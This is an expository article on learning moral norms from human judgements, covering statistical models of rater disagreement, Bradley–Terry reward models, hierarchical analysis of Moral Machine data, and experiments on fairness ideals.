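# Learning moral norms from human judgements, and the problem of individual variation in views of fairness

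## What does it mean to learn a moral norm from people's judgements?

Learning moral norms from human judgements means putting moral cases to many people, recording their answers, and looking for a small set of standards that would account for them. Psychologists and behavioural economists use this method to find out what people think is fair, and AI developers use a version of it to train systems on human ratings. People disagree in both settings, so whoever uses the method has to decide how to interpret the disagreement.

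In a simple example, Ana packs 60 boxes and Ben packs 40, and their employer has a £100 bonus to divide between them. Three outsiders, who get none of the money, each propose a division. Rosa gives Ana £50, Samir gives her £60 to match her share of the boxes, and Tom gives her £55. Nobody gives Ben the larger share, so all three may accept that doing more should never earn a person less, and differ only over how much extra it should earn. Or they may hold different rules, with Rosa believing in equal shares, Samir in pay by output, and Tom torn between the two. Tom may also have just picked a number, and would pick another next week.

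The three numbers are *judgement data* (recorded answers to moral cases), and the people who supply them are *raters*. Judgement data can also be choices between two options, ratings on a scale or written verdicts. *Scruples* (2020), for example, collects a community's verdicts on 32,000 real-life anecdotes. It concedes that a label of right or wrong is a coarse record, since many decisions involve conflicting concerns and reasonable people disagree about them.

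"Doing more should never earn less" would be a *latent norm*, a standard that researchers don't observe directly but infer because it explains many judgements. A *fairness preference* is how one person wants benefits or burdens divided, apart from what that person would gain. Rosa, Samir and Tom gain nothing, so their answers are fairly good evidence of their fairness preferences. Ana's own proposal would be weaker evidence, because she could ask for £60 on principle or because she wants another £10.

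People's judgements across several related cases can identify the norm they follow, which a single judgement rarely does. In *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment* (2020), participants judged six versions of a case in which a man named John does something that is harmful only if enough other people do it too. Someone who applies a flat rule, or who considers only the effects of John's own action, should give the same verdict each time. About 55% of participants found the action acceptable in every version, and 18% found it unacceptable in every version. The other 27% changed their verdicts between versions. Their approval fell mainly where the harm sets in, as expected if they were asking what would happen if everybody acted like John. If the study had used only one version, people following quite different rules could have given the same answer.

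A norm learned in this way describes what people judge to be right. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) argues that because people could be mistaken, a study of what they do or believe cannot by itself establish what anyone ought to do. If 95 out of 100 raters gave Ana £60, that would be good evidence of a norm of pay by output among those raters, but it would not prove that Ana deserves the extra money. Whether an AI system should follow the norm anyway is a separate question.

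### Rawls's procedure

In *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951), the philosopher John Rawls asked whether there is a reasonable method for deciding between competing interests. He took inductive logic as his model. Logicians look at how people judge credibility in daily life and in science, and try to state the criteria behind those judgements. Rawls proposed to treat moral decisions the same way.

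Rawls counts decisions as evidence only if they come from *competent moral judges*, people of at least normal intelligence who know the ordinary facts about the world and the particular facts of the case. They keep an open mind, look for reasons on both sides and try to allow for their own biases. They can also imagine each of the conflicting interests as if it were their own. Rawls avoids defining competence by the principles a person holds, because the argument would then be circular, with the principles drawing support from people he had picked for accepting them.

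A competent judge's decision counts only if it is a *considered judgement*, which has to meet seven conditions. The judge must be safe from the consequences of the decision and must not stand to gain from it. The case must be an actual conflict of interests, preferably an ordinary one, and the judge must have looked into the facts and given the parties a hearing. The judge must feel certain. The judgement must be stable, meaning that competent judges at other times and places decide similar cases the same way. Finally, it must be intuitive, meaning that the judge does not reach it by consciously applying an ethical principle, because a decision derived from a principle is not a fair test of that principle.

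The judgements that survive are then given an *explication*, a set of principles that would yield the same decision in each case if a competent person applied them deliberately. Rawls does not claim that the judges had these principles in mind, and he calls the actual causes of their judgements irrelevant. An explication fails only if it contradicts some considered judgement or does not cover it, and other things being equal, fewer principles are better. He describes the aim as expressing "the invariant" in the judgements, and expects individual predilections to cancel out once the evidence covers many people and a wide variety of cases.

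In his view, even a perfect fit would be only one reason to accept the principles, and would not be enough to justify them. People should also come to accept them in open discussion, and the principles should settle cases that people had found difficult. There should also be cases where a principle conflicts with a considered judgement and people, on reflection, give up the judgement and keep the principle.

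His own draft principles show how this might work. Under them, the decider should rank claims by strength and satisfy equal claims equally. If the good can't be divided, drawing the highest card is a fair way to choose among people with equal claims. The strength of a claim depends on the needs, wants or likings that the good can satisfy, so a claim to a share of food depends on need. Read literally, this means Ana's employer should ask how much she and Ben need the money and ignore the boxes. Samir's answer seems to count against the draft.

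It would if it were admissible, but the case is hypothetical, and Rawls excludes hypothetical cases. His stability condition would also rule it out. In his example of an unstable judgement, a third of the judges decide one way, a third decide the opposite way and the rest do not know, which is close to the split among Rosa, Samir and Tom. He writes that none of those judgements count, because it seems unreasonable to trust a judgement about which competent people disagree.

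So the procedure finds shared standards partly by setting aside cases where people disagree. O'Neil (1976), in *On Rawls' Justification Procedure*, regards this as a merit. The philosopher R. M. Hare had accused Rawls of relying on intuitions, and Peter Singer had accused him of relativism. O'Neil replies that the method admits only consensus judgements, and that any moral argument must appeal to a consensus somewhere. That seems a reasonable defence of a method for justifying principles, but the consensus rule discards much of what a study of people's views on fairness would need to explain.

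Later researchers have tended to keep the basic idea but drop the filters. *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) describes Delphi, an AI system trained on crowdworkers' answers to predict moral judgements, and names Rawls as a forerunner. Without the filters, contested cases stay in the data, so researchers need some way to analyse the disagreement.

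### The four parts of a judgement

Suppose a researcher has put many bonus cases to many raters. Statistically, each answer is a sum of four parts:

$$y_{ijt} = n_j + a_i + d_{ij} + e_{ijt}$$

Here $y_{ijt}$ is what rater $i$ says about case $j$ on occasion $t$.

- $n_j$ is the shared norm's contribution, the answer towards which raters as a group tend in this case. Say it is £55 for Ana.
- $a_i$ is the rater's general leaning. Samir might favour the more productive worker by an extra £1 in every case.
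- $d_{ij}$ is the rater's particular response to this kind of case. Samir may think output matters a great deal in packing boxes and hardly at all in nursing.
- $e_{ijt}$ is *noise*, a change in one person's answers to the same case that reflects no change in the person's standards. Fatigue or a misread number would do it.

*Machine individuality* (Kriegmair and Wulff, 2026) uses the same sum for ratings from language models. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar sum for people who label data, with an extra term for items so ambiguous that any rater would find them hard.

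General leanings are awkward to interpret. Next Big Idea Club's *Noise*, a summary of the book by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, illustrates them with a tough judge and a lenient one, whose average sentences for the same ten defendants differ. Those differences matter to the defendants. On a rating scale, though, a leaning may be no more than a habit of using the high numbers. For that reason the researchers in *Idiosyncratic and shared contributions shape impressions from voices and faces* (2024) counted only the particular response, $d_{ij}$, as evidence of personal taste. (The book also counts the gap between the tough and the lenient judge as noise. Here the word covers only changes within one person.)

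The particular response and the noise are the hardest parts to tell apart. Suppose Samir's answers to other cases have shown his general leaning, so that the norm and leaning together predict £56, but he says £60. The remaining £4 is $d_{ij}$ plus $e_{ijt}$, and we can't tell from this one answer how much comes from each. The invented figures below, in pounds for Ana, illustrate this.

| Rater | Norm plus general leaning | First answer | Second answer if the gap is a particular response | Second answer if the gap is noise |
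|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rosa | 54 | 50 | 50 | 56 |
| Samir | 56 | 60 | 60 | 55 |
| Tom | 55 | 55 | 55 | 53 |

Nobody can tell from the first answers alone which of the two right-hand columns will follow. If Rosa and Samir give the same answers when they face the same case again, the £10 gap between them is a *stable difference*. If the gap was noise, they might even swap places. The direct way to find out is to ask the same people the same question again. Adding raters would not help, because each new rater brings two new unknowns, and adding cases helps only if the researcher assumes that they are all of one kind.

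Chew and colleagues illustrate the point with two raters who each judge twice whether remarks are offensive. One rater calls "You're being ridiculous" offensive both times, and the other calls it inoffensive both times. They also disagree at first about "That's the dumbest thing I've ever heard", but agree the second time, because one of them had made a mistake. After a single round, the two remarks would look equally divisive. The same problem affected 34.1% of the total variance in *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026), a study of automated essay scoring. Its design had only one observation for each combination of conditions, so it could not separate particular responses from pure error.

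When researchers do repeat a question, they can compare how well people agree with their own earlier answers and how well they agree with each other. In *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* (2018), people who rated unfamiliar faces on gender showed an average correlation of 0.87 with their own earlier ratings and 0.79 with other raters, so nearly everything stable in their ratings was also shared. For dominance the figures were 0.62 and 0.37, so a good deal of what was stable could be individual taste. Moral cases are harder to repeat, since people may remember them and give the answers they think the researcher expects. *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* (2022) therefore presented the same scenarios again after a week, with the characters renamed.

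### From choices to scores

Often the question asks for a choice and not a number: should the bonus go 60–40 or 50–50? Researchers then usually turn to a *random utility model*, in which people usually, but not always, choose the option they value more. Each option has a score $v$ for the person. At the moment of choice a random disturbance pushes each score up or down, and the person takes whichever option comes out on top. If the disturbances are independent and follow what statisticians call a Gumbel distribution, the probability of choosing option A over option B is

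$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(v_A - v_B)}}$$

This is the *Bradley–Terry model*, in which the log-odds of choosing A over B equal the difference between their scores. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) starts from positive "strengths" and gives the probability as $p_A/(p_A + p_B)$, which becomes the formula above when $p = e^{v}$.

Suppose the 60–40 split has a score of 2.1 and the equal split a score of 1.0. The difference is 1.1, $e^{-1.1}$ is about 0.33, and the probability of choosing 60–40 is 1/1.33, or about 75%. Scores of 12.1 and 11.0 would give the same 75%, so a researcher can infer only the difference between scores from choices, not their absolute level. To do this, the researcher applies the formula in reverse, inferring a difference of about 1.1 if 75 out of 100 choices are for the 60–40 split.

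Developers of AI systems do this on a large scale. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of a system's outputs, and developers fit a *reward model* that scores each output so that the Bradley–Terry formula predicts the comparisons as well as possible. They then train the system to produce outputs that score highly, with a penalty for moving too far from a reference version of the system, as *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) describes. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists other AI systems and automatic task checks as further sources of feedback, and treats the reward model as only a local approximation to a complex feedback process.

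The 75 choices in 100 could come from a hundred people who all mildly prefer the 60–40 split and would each pick it three times out of four. They could equally come from 75 people who would always pick it and 25 who never would. A reward model with a single score for each output fits both groups with the same score gap of 1.1, so training favours the 60–40 split in both cases. In the divided group, the formula treats the settled view of a quarter of the raters as noise.

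## How can a shared norm and each person's own values be inferred from the same answers?

If researchers record who gave which answer, they can distinguish the hundred people who mildly prefer the 60–40 split from the group with a settled minority. Suppose everyone chooses between the two splits in three similar cases. In the mild group, about 42 people would pick 60–40 all three times, and only one or two would never pick it. In the divided group, 75 would always pick it and 25 never would.

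Three answers still reveal little about any one person, since somebody who picked 60–40 every time could hold that view strongly or weakly. A *hierarchical model* helps by estimating a group's typical values and each member's own values together. It starts with a guess about each member based on the group's answers, then adjusts that guess using the member's own answers.

Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017), in *Learning a commonsense moral theory*, propose that children learn morality in much this way. A child watches a few adults make a few decisions and seldom hears the principles behind them, yet later has views on situations that nobody in the family has faced, so the child can't have copied those views. On their theory the child infers *weights*, meaning how much an adult values the welfare of relatives, friends, group members and strangers. An adult who hires a brother over a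 stranger probably gives relatives a large weight. Some societies regard such hiring as corruption and others as a duty, so the child has to learn the local weights from examples. Because adults in one society tend to have similar weights, what the child learns about an aunt's weights is also some evidence about a neighbour's.

In the theory, learners set their own weights partly by adopting the values of people they care about, which over generations would tend to average out a society's views. They also adjust their weights to fit their attachments, so someone who grows fond of one member of a distrusted group may come to value the whole group. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues explore these ideas in simulations, which can show that such a learner would succeed but not that children learn this way.

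*A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) applies the weights and hierarchical inference from this theory to adults' answers about self-driving cars.

### The Moral Machine data

The answers came from the Moral Machine, an online game described in full in *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018). In each scenario, the brakes of a self-driving car have failed. The car can stay on course or swerve, and either choice kills one group and spares another. Each group has one to five characters from a cast of 20, which includes babies, doctors, criminals, dogs and cats. Users click on the outcome they prefer. Over 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories made 39.61 million of these decisions.

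Each session has 13 dilemmas, one of which is entirely random. The other 12 are split evenly among six contrasts: male or female, young or old, fit or less fit, high or low status, human or pet, and more lives or fewer. In every dilemma, the software also randomly picks which group dies if the car does nothing, whether one group is riding in the car, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally.

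About 26 million dilemmas are possible, so users almost never see the same one twice. This variety helps researchers test many principles at once, but without repeated answers they can't measure noise directly. They also have little data on each person, since 2.3 million people made 39.61 million decisions, an average of only about 17 each.

Awad and colleagues mainly report averages. For each attribute, they compared how often users spared characters with it and without it, averaging over everything else in the dilemma. Users spared young characters more often than old ones, by 49 percentage points. They also strongly preferred to save humans over animals and more lives over fewer.

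Nearly half a million users also gave their age, education, gender, income, politics and religion. None of these characteristics changed any preference by as much as 0.1, or reversed one. These are comparisons of group averages, although Awad and colleagues discuss them under the heading of individual variation. The small differences don't show that individuals agree, because men and women could have identical averages even if the men disagreed sharply among themselves.

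The users chose to take part, and Awad and colleagues think they are closer to the internet-connected, tech-savvy public than to any country's whole population. Bigman and Gray (2020) argue in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* that forcing people to choose between victims produces the apparent wish to treat lives unequally. Both points matter a great deal to anyone who wants to use the results to programme cars, but less to Kim and colleagues, who used the data to test a method of inference.

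### From characters to weights

Their model first represents each outcome as a list of 24 numbers, $\Theta$. These numbers count the characters that the choice would save and record circumstances such as crossing on a red light. If the choice saves two old men, the entry for "old man" is 2.

People presumably don't have a separate attitude to each of the 20 characters, so the model translates characters into 18 more abstract features. A female doctor, for example, counts towards both "female" and "doctor". The translation is a table $A$ of zeros and ones, with a row for each feature and a column for each entry in the list:

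$$F(\Theta) = A\Theta$$

Each person $i$ has a weight for each feature, and the utility of an outcome (its score for that person) is the weighted sum of its features:

$$u_i(\Theta) = w_i^{\top} F(\Theta) = \sum_{d} w_{id}\, F_d(\Theta)$$

Here $F_d(\Theta)$ is the amount of feature $d$ in the outcome and $w_{id}$ is person $i$'s weight for it. If $\Theta_1$ lists those saved when the car swerves and $\Theta_0$ those saved when it stays, the probability that the person chooses to swerve is

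$$P(Y_i = 1) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-[u_i(\Theta_1) - u_i(\Theta_0)]}}$$

This is the Bradley–Terry formula again, except that the scores now come from features. A researcher can therefore predict choices between outcomes that nobody has judged.

Two invented respondents, Maja and Lars, must choose between swerving, which would save a girl, and staying, which would save two old men. Both give 1.0 for each person saved and −0.2 for each one who is old. Maja adds 1.5 for someone young, and Lars adds 0.3. For Maja, swerving scores 2.5 and staying scores 1.6, so she chooses to swerve with 71% probability. For Lars, swerving scores 1.3, and the probability falls to 43%. They tend to choose differently because of their weights for youth, although they agree on the other two weights.

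So far nothing connects Maja to Lars. The hierarchical part of the model is the assumption that each person's weights come from a normal distribution, or bell curve, around the weights of their group:

$$w_i \sim \text{Normal}(w^g, \Sigma^g)$$

- $w_i$ is the full set of person $i$'s weights.
- $w^g$ is the group's mean for each weight. Kim and colleagues call it the group norm.
- $\Sigma^g$ is the covariance matrix, a table with a row and a column for each feature. The entries on its diagonal are variances, which measure how much members of the group differ on each weight. The other entries record which weights go together.

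Kim and colleagues expect, for instance, that people who put a high value on infants will also put a high value on pregnant women. If the data support this, a respondent's choices about infants help to estimate how much weight that person gives to pregnancy, even if few of the 13 dilemmas involved a pregnant woman.

The model estimates all these quantities at once, using Bayes' rule:

$$P(w, w^g, \Sigma^g \mid \Theta, Y) \propto P(Y \mid w, \Theta)\; P(w \mid w^g, \Sigma^g)\; P(w^g)\; P(\Sigma^g)$$

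The left side is the probability of a complete set of estimates, given the dilemmas and the answers. On the right, the first factor is high when each person's weights fit that person's own answers. The second is high when people's weights are close to their group's mean, allowing for how much the group varies. The last two are starting assumptions about the group, which Kim and colleagues centred on no preference. In one illustration, they fitted the model to 1,287 answers from 99 Danish respondents and estimated a mean and covariance matrix for the group and a set of weights for each respondent.

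In the four-part sum, $w^g$ represents the shared norm, and the difference between $w_i$ and $w^g$ represents what is particular to the person. But the model can account for a particular response only if one of the 18 features captures it. Suppose Lars would normally save a child but makes an exception when the child is with a criminal. If no feature represents that combination, his exception is counted as chance.

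### Shrinkage

Each Danish respondent gave 13 answers, but the model has 18 weights per person. One person's answers are too few to determine all 18 weights, so each person's estimate also has to draw on the other respondents' answers. This pulls the estimates towards the group mean, an effect statisticians call *shrinkage*.

A single weight is enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the group's mean weight for being young is 0.5, and the true variance between people is 1. Maja's own answers, taken alone, point to a weight of 2.0. How far the model should trust that raw estimate depends on its error variance, which measures how much the estimate would jump around if she answered other dilemmas of the same kind. If the errors are also normally distributed, the best estimate is

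$$\hat{w}_i = w^g + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma_i^2}\,(r_i - w^g)$$

where $r_i$ is the raw estimate, $\tau^2$ is the variance between people and $\sigma_i^2$ is the error variance. With an error variance of 3, the fraction is 1/(1 + 3), or 0.25. The model keeps a quarter of the distance between Maja and the group, and her estimate becomes 0.5 + 0.25 × 1.5 = 0.875. If she had answered many more dilemmas and brought the error variance down to 0.25, the fraction would be 0.8 and her estimate 1.7. (The logistic model has no formula this simple, but its estimates move in the same way.)

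| Error variance | Share of the gap that the model keeps | Maja's estimate | Variance of everyone's raw estimates | Variance of everyone's shrunken estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.875 | 4 | 0.25 |
| 0.25 | 0.80 | 1.7 | 1.25 | 0.80 |

The true variance between people is 1 in both rows. With few answers, the raw estimates have a variance of 4, because errors spread them further apart than people's true values are. The shrunken estimates have a variance of 0.25, so people look much more alike than they are. With more answers, both variances move closer to 1.

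Shrinkage helps predict a person's next choice. In the sparse case, it cuts the average squared error from 3 to 0.75. But the shrunken estimates are a bad guide to how much people disagree, and they are most distorted for people with unusual values. In the sparse case, someone with a raw estimate of 1.0 moves by 0.375, while Maja moves by 1.125. A plot of the shrunken estimates for a thousand lightly sampled people would show a consensus that the method had partly created. The variances in $\Sigma^g$ are a better measure of disagreement, because the model estimates them separately and allows for how uncertain each person's weights are.

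### Does information about the group improve predictions?

To test the model, Kim and colleagues selected 10,000 respondents at random from those who had finished at least one session. They drew samples of 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 people and treated each sample as one group. They fitted the model to each person's first eight answers and checked its predictions against the other five. They ran the same test on three simpler models.

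| Model | What receives a weight | Whose weights | What one person's answers reveal about another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character model | Each character and circumstance | One set for everybody | Everything, since all share the same weights |
| Feature model | Abstract features | One set for everybody | Everything, since all share the same weights |
| Separate-person model | Abstract features | One set for each person | Nothing |
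| Hierarchical model | Abstract features | One set for each person | The group's mean, and which weights go together |

As the samples grew, the predictions of the character, feature and hierarchical models became more accurate. The separate-person model did not improve, as one would expect, because it learns about Maja only from her eight answers, however many other people there are. Kim and colleagues describe this pattern in their text without giving numbers, and plot the accuracies in a chart.

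They interpret the gap between the character and feature models as the gain from using abstract features, the gap between the feature and hierarchical models as the gain from letting individuals differ, and the gap between the separate-person and hierarchical models as the gain from using information about the group.

The last two readings are slightly oversimplified. Unlike the other two models, the hierarchical model also has a covariance matrix, so some of its advantage may come from information about which values go together. To measure that part separately, Kim and colleagues would have needed a further model with individual weights and a group mean but no covariances.

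The test was also fairly easy, because the five held-out answers came from the same session as the first eight. Good predictions suggest that a person's weights apply to new dilemmas of the same type a few minutes later, but they don't show that the weights would still hold after a week or apply to Ana's bonus. Kim and colleagues suggest trying the model on moral dilemmas in other contexts.

They checked the model's predictions against one other kind of evidence, the time people took to answer. Among 1,727 American respondents, leaving out times over two minutes, people answered faster when the model put the probability of swerving well above or below 50%, and slower when it was close to 50%. The model had not used response times, so this is some reason to think that people find its near-ties hard. But crowded dilemmas could both take longer to read and be harder to predict, which weakens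 this evidence.

### Finding the principles a model has missed

Kim and colleagues had to decide in advance which features mattered. In *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019) worked on how to find features that researchers have not thought of.

They took some 15.2 million Moral Machine decisions between two groups of pedestrians and began with a simple model. The value of saving one side is

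$$v_{\text{side}} = \sum_i u_i l_i + \sum_m \lambda_m f_m$$

where $l_i$ is the number of characters of type $i$ on that side and $u_i$ is the value of each. The second sum adds moral rules: $f_m$ is 1 if rule $m$ applies to the side and 0 if it doesn't, and $\lambda_m$ is the strength of the rule. At first there were two rules, a penalty if saving the side meant swerving and a penalty if its pedestrians were crossing illegally.

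They also trained a neural network on the same dilemmas. The network had no built-in theory of morality and could combine the characters and circumstances in any way that improved its predictions. It did worse than the simple model with little data but better with enough, so the answers contained some regularity that the simple model missed.

The obvious way to find it would be to look up the dilemmas where the simple model's predictions were furthest from people's actual answers. Agrawal and colleagues show why this goes wrong. Let $f(x)$ be the true tendency in dilemma $x$, $g(x)$ the simple model's prediction, and $y$ the recorded answer, which equals $f(x)$ plus random error with variance $\sigma_\epsilon^2$. Then

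$$\mathbb{E}[(y - g(x))^2] = \mathbb{E}[(f(x) - g(x))^2] + \sigma_\epsilon^2$$

The gap between a model's predictions and the data combines the model's real mistakes with error in the data. Among millions of dilemmas, the largest gaps will mostly come from error in the data. Agrawal and colleagues therefore compared the simple model with the network's predictions, which average out much of that error, rather than with the raw data. This works once the network's mistakes are smaller than the error in the data. They call the method *scientific regret minimization* because it counts only the mistakes that a better model could have avoided.

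The largest gap between the simple model and the data came from a dilemma in which a car was heading for four people and the alternative was to hit a dog and three cats. Of 649 respondents, 99.4% apparently chose to kill the people. In 44 very similar dilemmas, between 11.3% and 25.5% did. The simple model had predicted 11.5% and the network 16.8%, so both were probably close to the truth. Agrawal and colleagues attributed the result to noise, but with 649 independent answers, chance would shift the percentage by only a point or two. A recording fault or repeated answers from a few users seems more likely.

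The gaps between the simple model and the network were more useful. An earlier paper on the project, *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019), gives the example of a pregnant woman crossing illegally in front of the car and a cat crossing legally on the other side. About 78% of users saved the woman. The network predicted 80%, but the simple model predicted only 41%. The simple model subtracted one penalty because she was breaking the law and another because saving her meant swerving, and together these outweighed the difference in value between a woman and a cat. Users evidently didn't combine the factors this way. The researchers added a rule to the model that favours humans whenever the choice is between humans and animals.

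They then repeated the comparison. The improved model made errors when the humans were criminals, whom users were less inclined to save, so they added an exception for them in the next version. After four rounds, the simple model's accuracy matched the network's.

| Model | Choices it predicts correctly |
|---|---|
| Values for characters only | 71.9% |
| Plus penalties for swerving and illegal crossing | 75.6% |
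| Plus rules for the six contrasts, such as humans or animals | 76.0% |
| After four rounds of additions | 76.8% |
| Neural network | 76.8% |
| Using the actual vote in each dilemma | 80.4% |

A search like this can turn up patterns that exist only in one dataset, so Agrawal and colleagues registered their predictions in advance and tested them on 2,086 new participants. In all 18 comparisons, participants deciding between a human and a dog saved criminals less often than they saved other people. Participants also seemed to excuse children for crossing illegally, but less so when an adult crossed with them. Three of the four differences predicted for the children appeared, and seven of the eight comparisons where the researchers expected no difference showed none.

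Every weight in this model describes the participants as a group, so the model might fit their combined answers very well even if no individual follows its rule. If 70% of participants save a criminal over a dog, that could be because each participant gives criminals a reduced value, or because most people ignore criminal records and a minority refuse to save criminals at all. The follow-up experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, because only six of its 24 dilemmas set a criminal against a dog, each participant saw just four of the 24, and the analysis compared percentages across participants.

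The last row of the table shows the same limit. Someone who knew how people had voted on each dilemma and always predicted the majority's choice would be right 80.4% of the time, and no model that makes the same prediction for everybody can do better on these data. The remaining fifth of the answers went against the majority. Some of them presumably came from people who would go against it again, and only a model with individual weights could try to predict those answers.

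### When does a group mean describe a norm?

Kim and colleagues estimate individual weights, but they call the group's mean its norm. A latent norm, as defined earlier, has to explain many people's judgements, which a mean does not necessarily do.

In the shrinkage example, the mean weight for being young was 0.5 and the variance between people was 1. If the weights are normally distributed, about 31% of people have a negative weight, which means that they count youth against a character even though the group favours the young on average. If the variance were 0.04, fewer than 1% would have a negative weight, and it would be reasonable to speak of a shared norm. The mean is the same in both cases, so a researcher who reports it should report the variance too.

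Even the variance can mislead if the weights in a group don't follow a bell curve. Suppose half the members have a weight of 1.5 and the other half a weight of −0.5. The mean is 0.5 and the variance is 1, as before, but nobody has a weight near 0.5. Kim and colleagues' model assumes a single bell curve, so it would summarise these two camps as one group with a mild preference for the young. With few answers per person, it would also pull its estimates for members of both camps towards 0.5. A *mixture model*, which treats a population as a few types and estimates the share of each, can represent the camps directly.

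The researcher's choice of group also matters. In the prediction test, a "group" was a random sample of website users from anywhere in the world. Awad and colleagues found that users in a cluster of mostly Asian and Islamic countries had a much weaker preference for saving the young than users in a mainly Latin American cluster. The mean of a sample that mixed the two would fall between them and change with the number of people from each. That mean would help with prediction, but calling it the norm of a community would be hard to justify.

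### How many answers does it take?

In *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) worked out how many comparisons per person a researcher needs to detect divisions of this kind. As in Kim and colleagues' model, a person's utility is a weighted sum of features. Ge, Halpern and colleagues treat each person's weights as a vector of length one, so people differ in the direction of their values but not in overall strength. They also assume that the researcher can sample as many people as necessary and ask them to make any comparison.

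They prove that one comparison per person is enough to find the population's mean weights, but not enough to find how much people vary. For example, suppose half the people in one population have a certain set of values and the other half have exactly the opposite values, while in another population every possible set of values is equally common. If each person answers only one question, both populations will split 50–50 whatever the question is, so adding respondents would not help distinguish them.

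If each person answers two unrelated questions, a population where all values are equally common splits evenly among the four possible pairs of answers. In the population with two camps, everyone in a camp gives the same pair, so only two of the four pairs appear. Ge and colleagues prove that two comparisons per person are in general enough to recover the whole distribution of values, including its camps, even when people answer with some randomness, as in the Bradley–Terry model. But the researcher must know which two answers came from the same person, and datasets for training AI systems usually don't keep that information.

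With two answers per person, researchers can therefore learn that a population is divided, if enough people take part. But they can't determine Maja's own weights, because many different sets of weights would have led her to the same two choices. To infer an individual's values, they need more answers, better questions, or assumptions about what people are like.

*Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025) takes the last route. It models how someone with given values would act in a strategic game, then works backwards from an ambiguous choice to the values that might have produced it. The paper treats this as a first step towards judging character, which it describes as a compact summary of how a person is likely to behave in future situations. Such a summary saves effort, but it depends on the person behaving consistently across situations.

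*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) tests whether a language model can infer a person's values from examples. It uses data from 132 people who each decided which patient should receive a kidney in 40 cases. The language model is given 20 of a person's decisions and predicts the other 20. For comparison, the researchers fitted a decision tree and a small neural network to each person's 20 decisions separately. Like Kim and colleagues' separate-person model, these learn nothing from the other 131 people. A hierarchical model would have been a stronger baseline and a better test of whether the language model adds anything to what can be learned from the group's answers.

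Everyday conflicts are harder to reduce to a set of features than patients or pedestrians are. *SOLAR* (2025) tried to predict individual Reddit users' moral judgements of social situations. Given five examples of a user's past judgements or comments, language models scored only about 56 to 57 out of 100 on controversial situations by one measure, and 59 to 62 by another. The best of these results came when the researchers chose five examples that included different verdicts, probably because five verdicts of "wrong" give little idea of what the user would accept. Describing users by a standard list of ten basic values gave scores of 55 and 61 on the same measures, and *SOLAR* suggests that ten fixed values may be too abstract to capture how differently people see the same situation.

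## Which ideas of fairness do people hold, and how common is each?

In Kim and colleagues' model, each person could in principle have different moral weights. Economists who study fairness usually assume instead that each person holds one of a few *fairness ideals*, which are rules that determine the fair division in every case, and then estimate how many people hold each one.

How someone would split Ana and Ben's bonus doesn't always show which of these ideals they hold. Rosa's £50 suggests she favours equal shares, but Samir's £60 is ambiguous. He may think that Ana deserves more for working harder, or that people should keep whatever they produce, however they came to produce it. To find out which he believes, a researcher would need a case where luck also affects output, for instance because Ana happened to get the faster packing machine.

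### Three ideals and one division

In *The Pluralism of Fairness Ideals*, Cappelen, Hole and colleagues (2007) designed an experiment around cases like that. Two people each choose how much to invest, and each investment grows at a rate the investor did not choose. Person 1 invests $q_1$ at a rate of return $a_1$ and produces an income of $a_1q_1$. Person 2 produces $a_2q_2$, and together they have $X = a_1q_1 + a_2q_2$ to divide. Each ideal has its own formula for $m$, person 1's fair income.

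*Strict egalitarianism* ignores where the income came from and divides it equally:

$$m^{SE} = \frac{X}{2}$$

*Liberal egalitarianism* holds people responsible for their choices but not for their luck. Each person's share of the income should match that person's share of the investment, so two people who invest the same amount should end up with the same income:

$$m^{LE} = \frac{q_1}{q_1 + q_2}\,X$$

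*Libertarianism*, in the narrow sense that the word has in these studies, lets both people keep what their own investment produced:

$$m^{L} = a_1 q_1$$

Suppose person 1 invests 200 kroner at a fourfold return and person 2 invests 100 at a twofold return. They produce 800 and 200, so they have 1,000 to divide.

| Ideal | Person 1's fair income | Person 2's fair income | What can justify a larger share |
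|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 500 | 500 | Nothing |
| Liberal egalitarian | 667 | 333 | Investing more |
| Libertarian | 800 | 200 | Investing more or having a better rate |

Other cases distinguish less well between the three ideals. If both people invest the same amount at the same rate, an equal split is fair under all three. If only the investments differ, liberal egalitarians and libertarians agree with each other. If only the rates differ, only libertarians accept an unequal split. If one person invests 100 at the fourfold rate and the other invests 200 at the twofold rate, both produce 400, so strict egalitarians and libertarians agree on equal shares, while liberal egalitarians would give the larger investor twice as much.

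### When the divider's own money is at stake

The participants were 96 first-year students at the Norwegian School of Economics and Business Administration. Each received 300 kroner, worth about 50 US dollars, and a randomly chosen rate of return that would either double or quadruple any investment. They could invest 0, 100 or 200 kroner in each of two games with different opponents, and keep the rest. Most of them (85) invested everything.

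In each game, both players then saw the two investments and the two rates, and each proposed a division of the total. For each student, one randomly chosen proposal from one of the games determined the payment. The average payment was 447 kroner for about 40 minutes, when a student's time was worth about 100 kroner an hour, so students could gain quite a lot of money by being selfish. A software fault spoiled one pair's answers in one game, which left 190 proposals.

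Students offered their opponent 27% of the total on average. They offered nothing in 31% of proposals and an exactly equal split in 27%.

The average offer cannot show which ideals the students held. In the worked division, a libertarian would offer 200 as person 1 and 800 as person 2. Two liberal egalitarians would offer 333 and 667, and two strict egalitarians would offer 500 each. The average is 500 in every case. This is true of any division, because a fair person 1 offers $X - m$ and a fair person 2 offers $m$, and these add up to $X$. An average of 27% shows that students wanted money for themselves, but it is equally compatible with all of them being libertarians or all of them being egalitarians.

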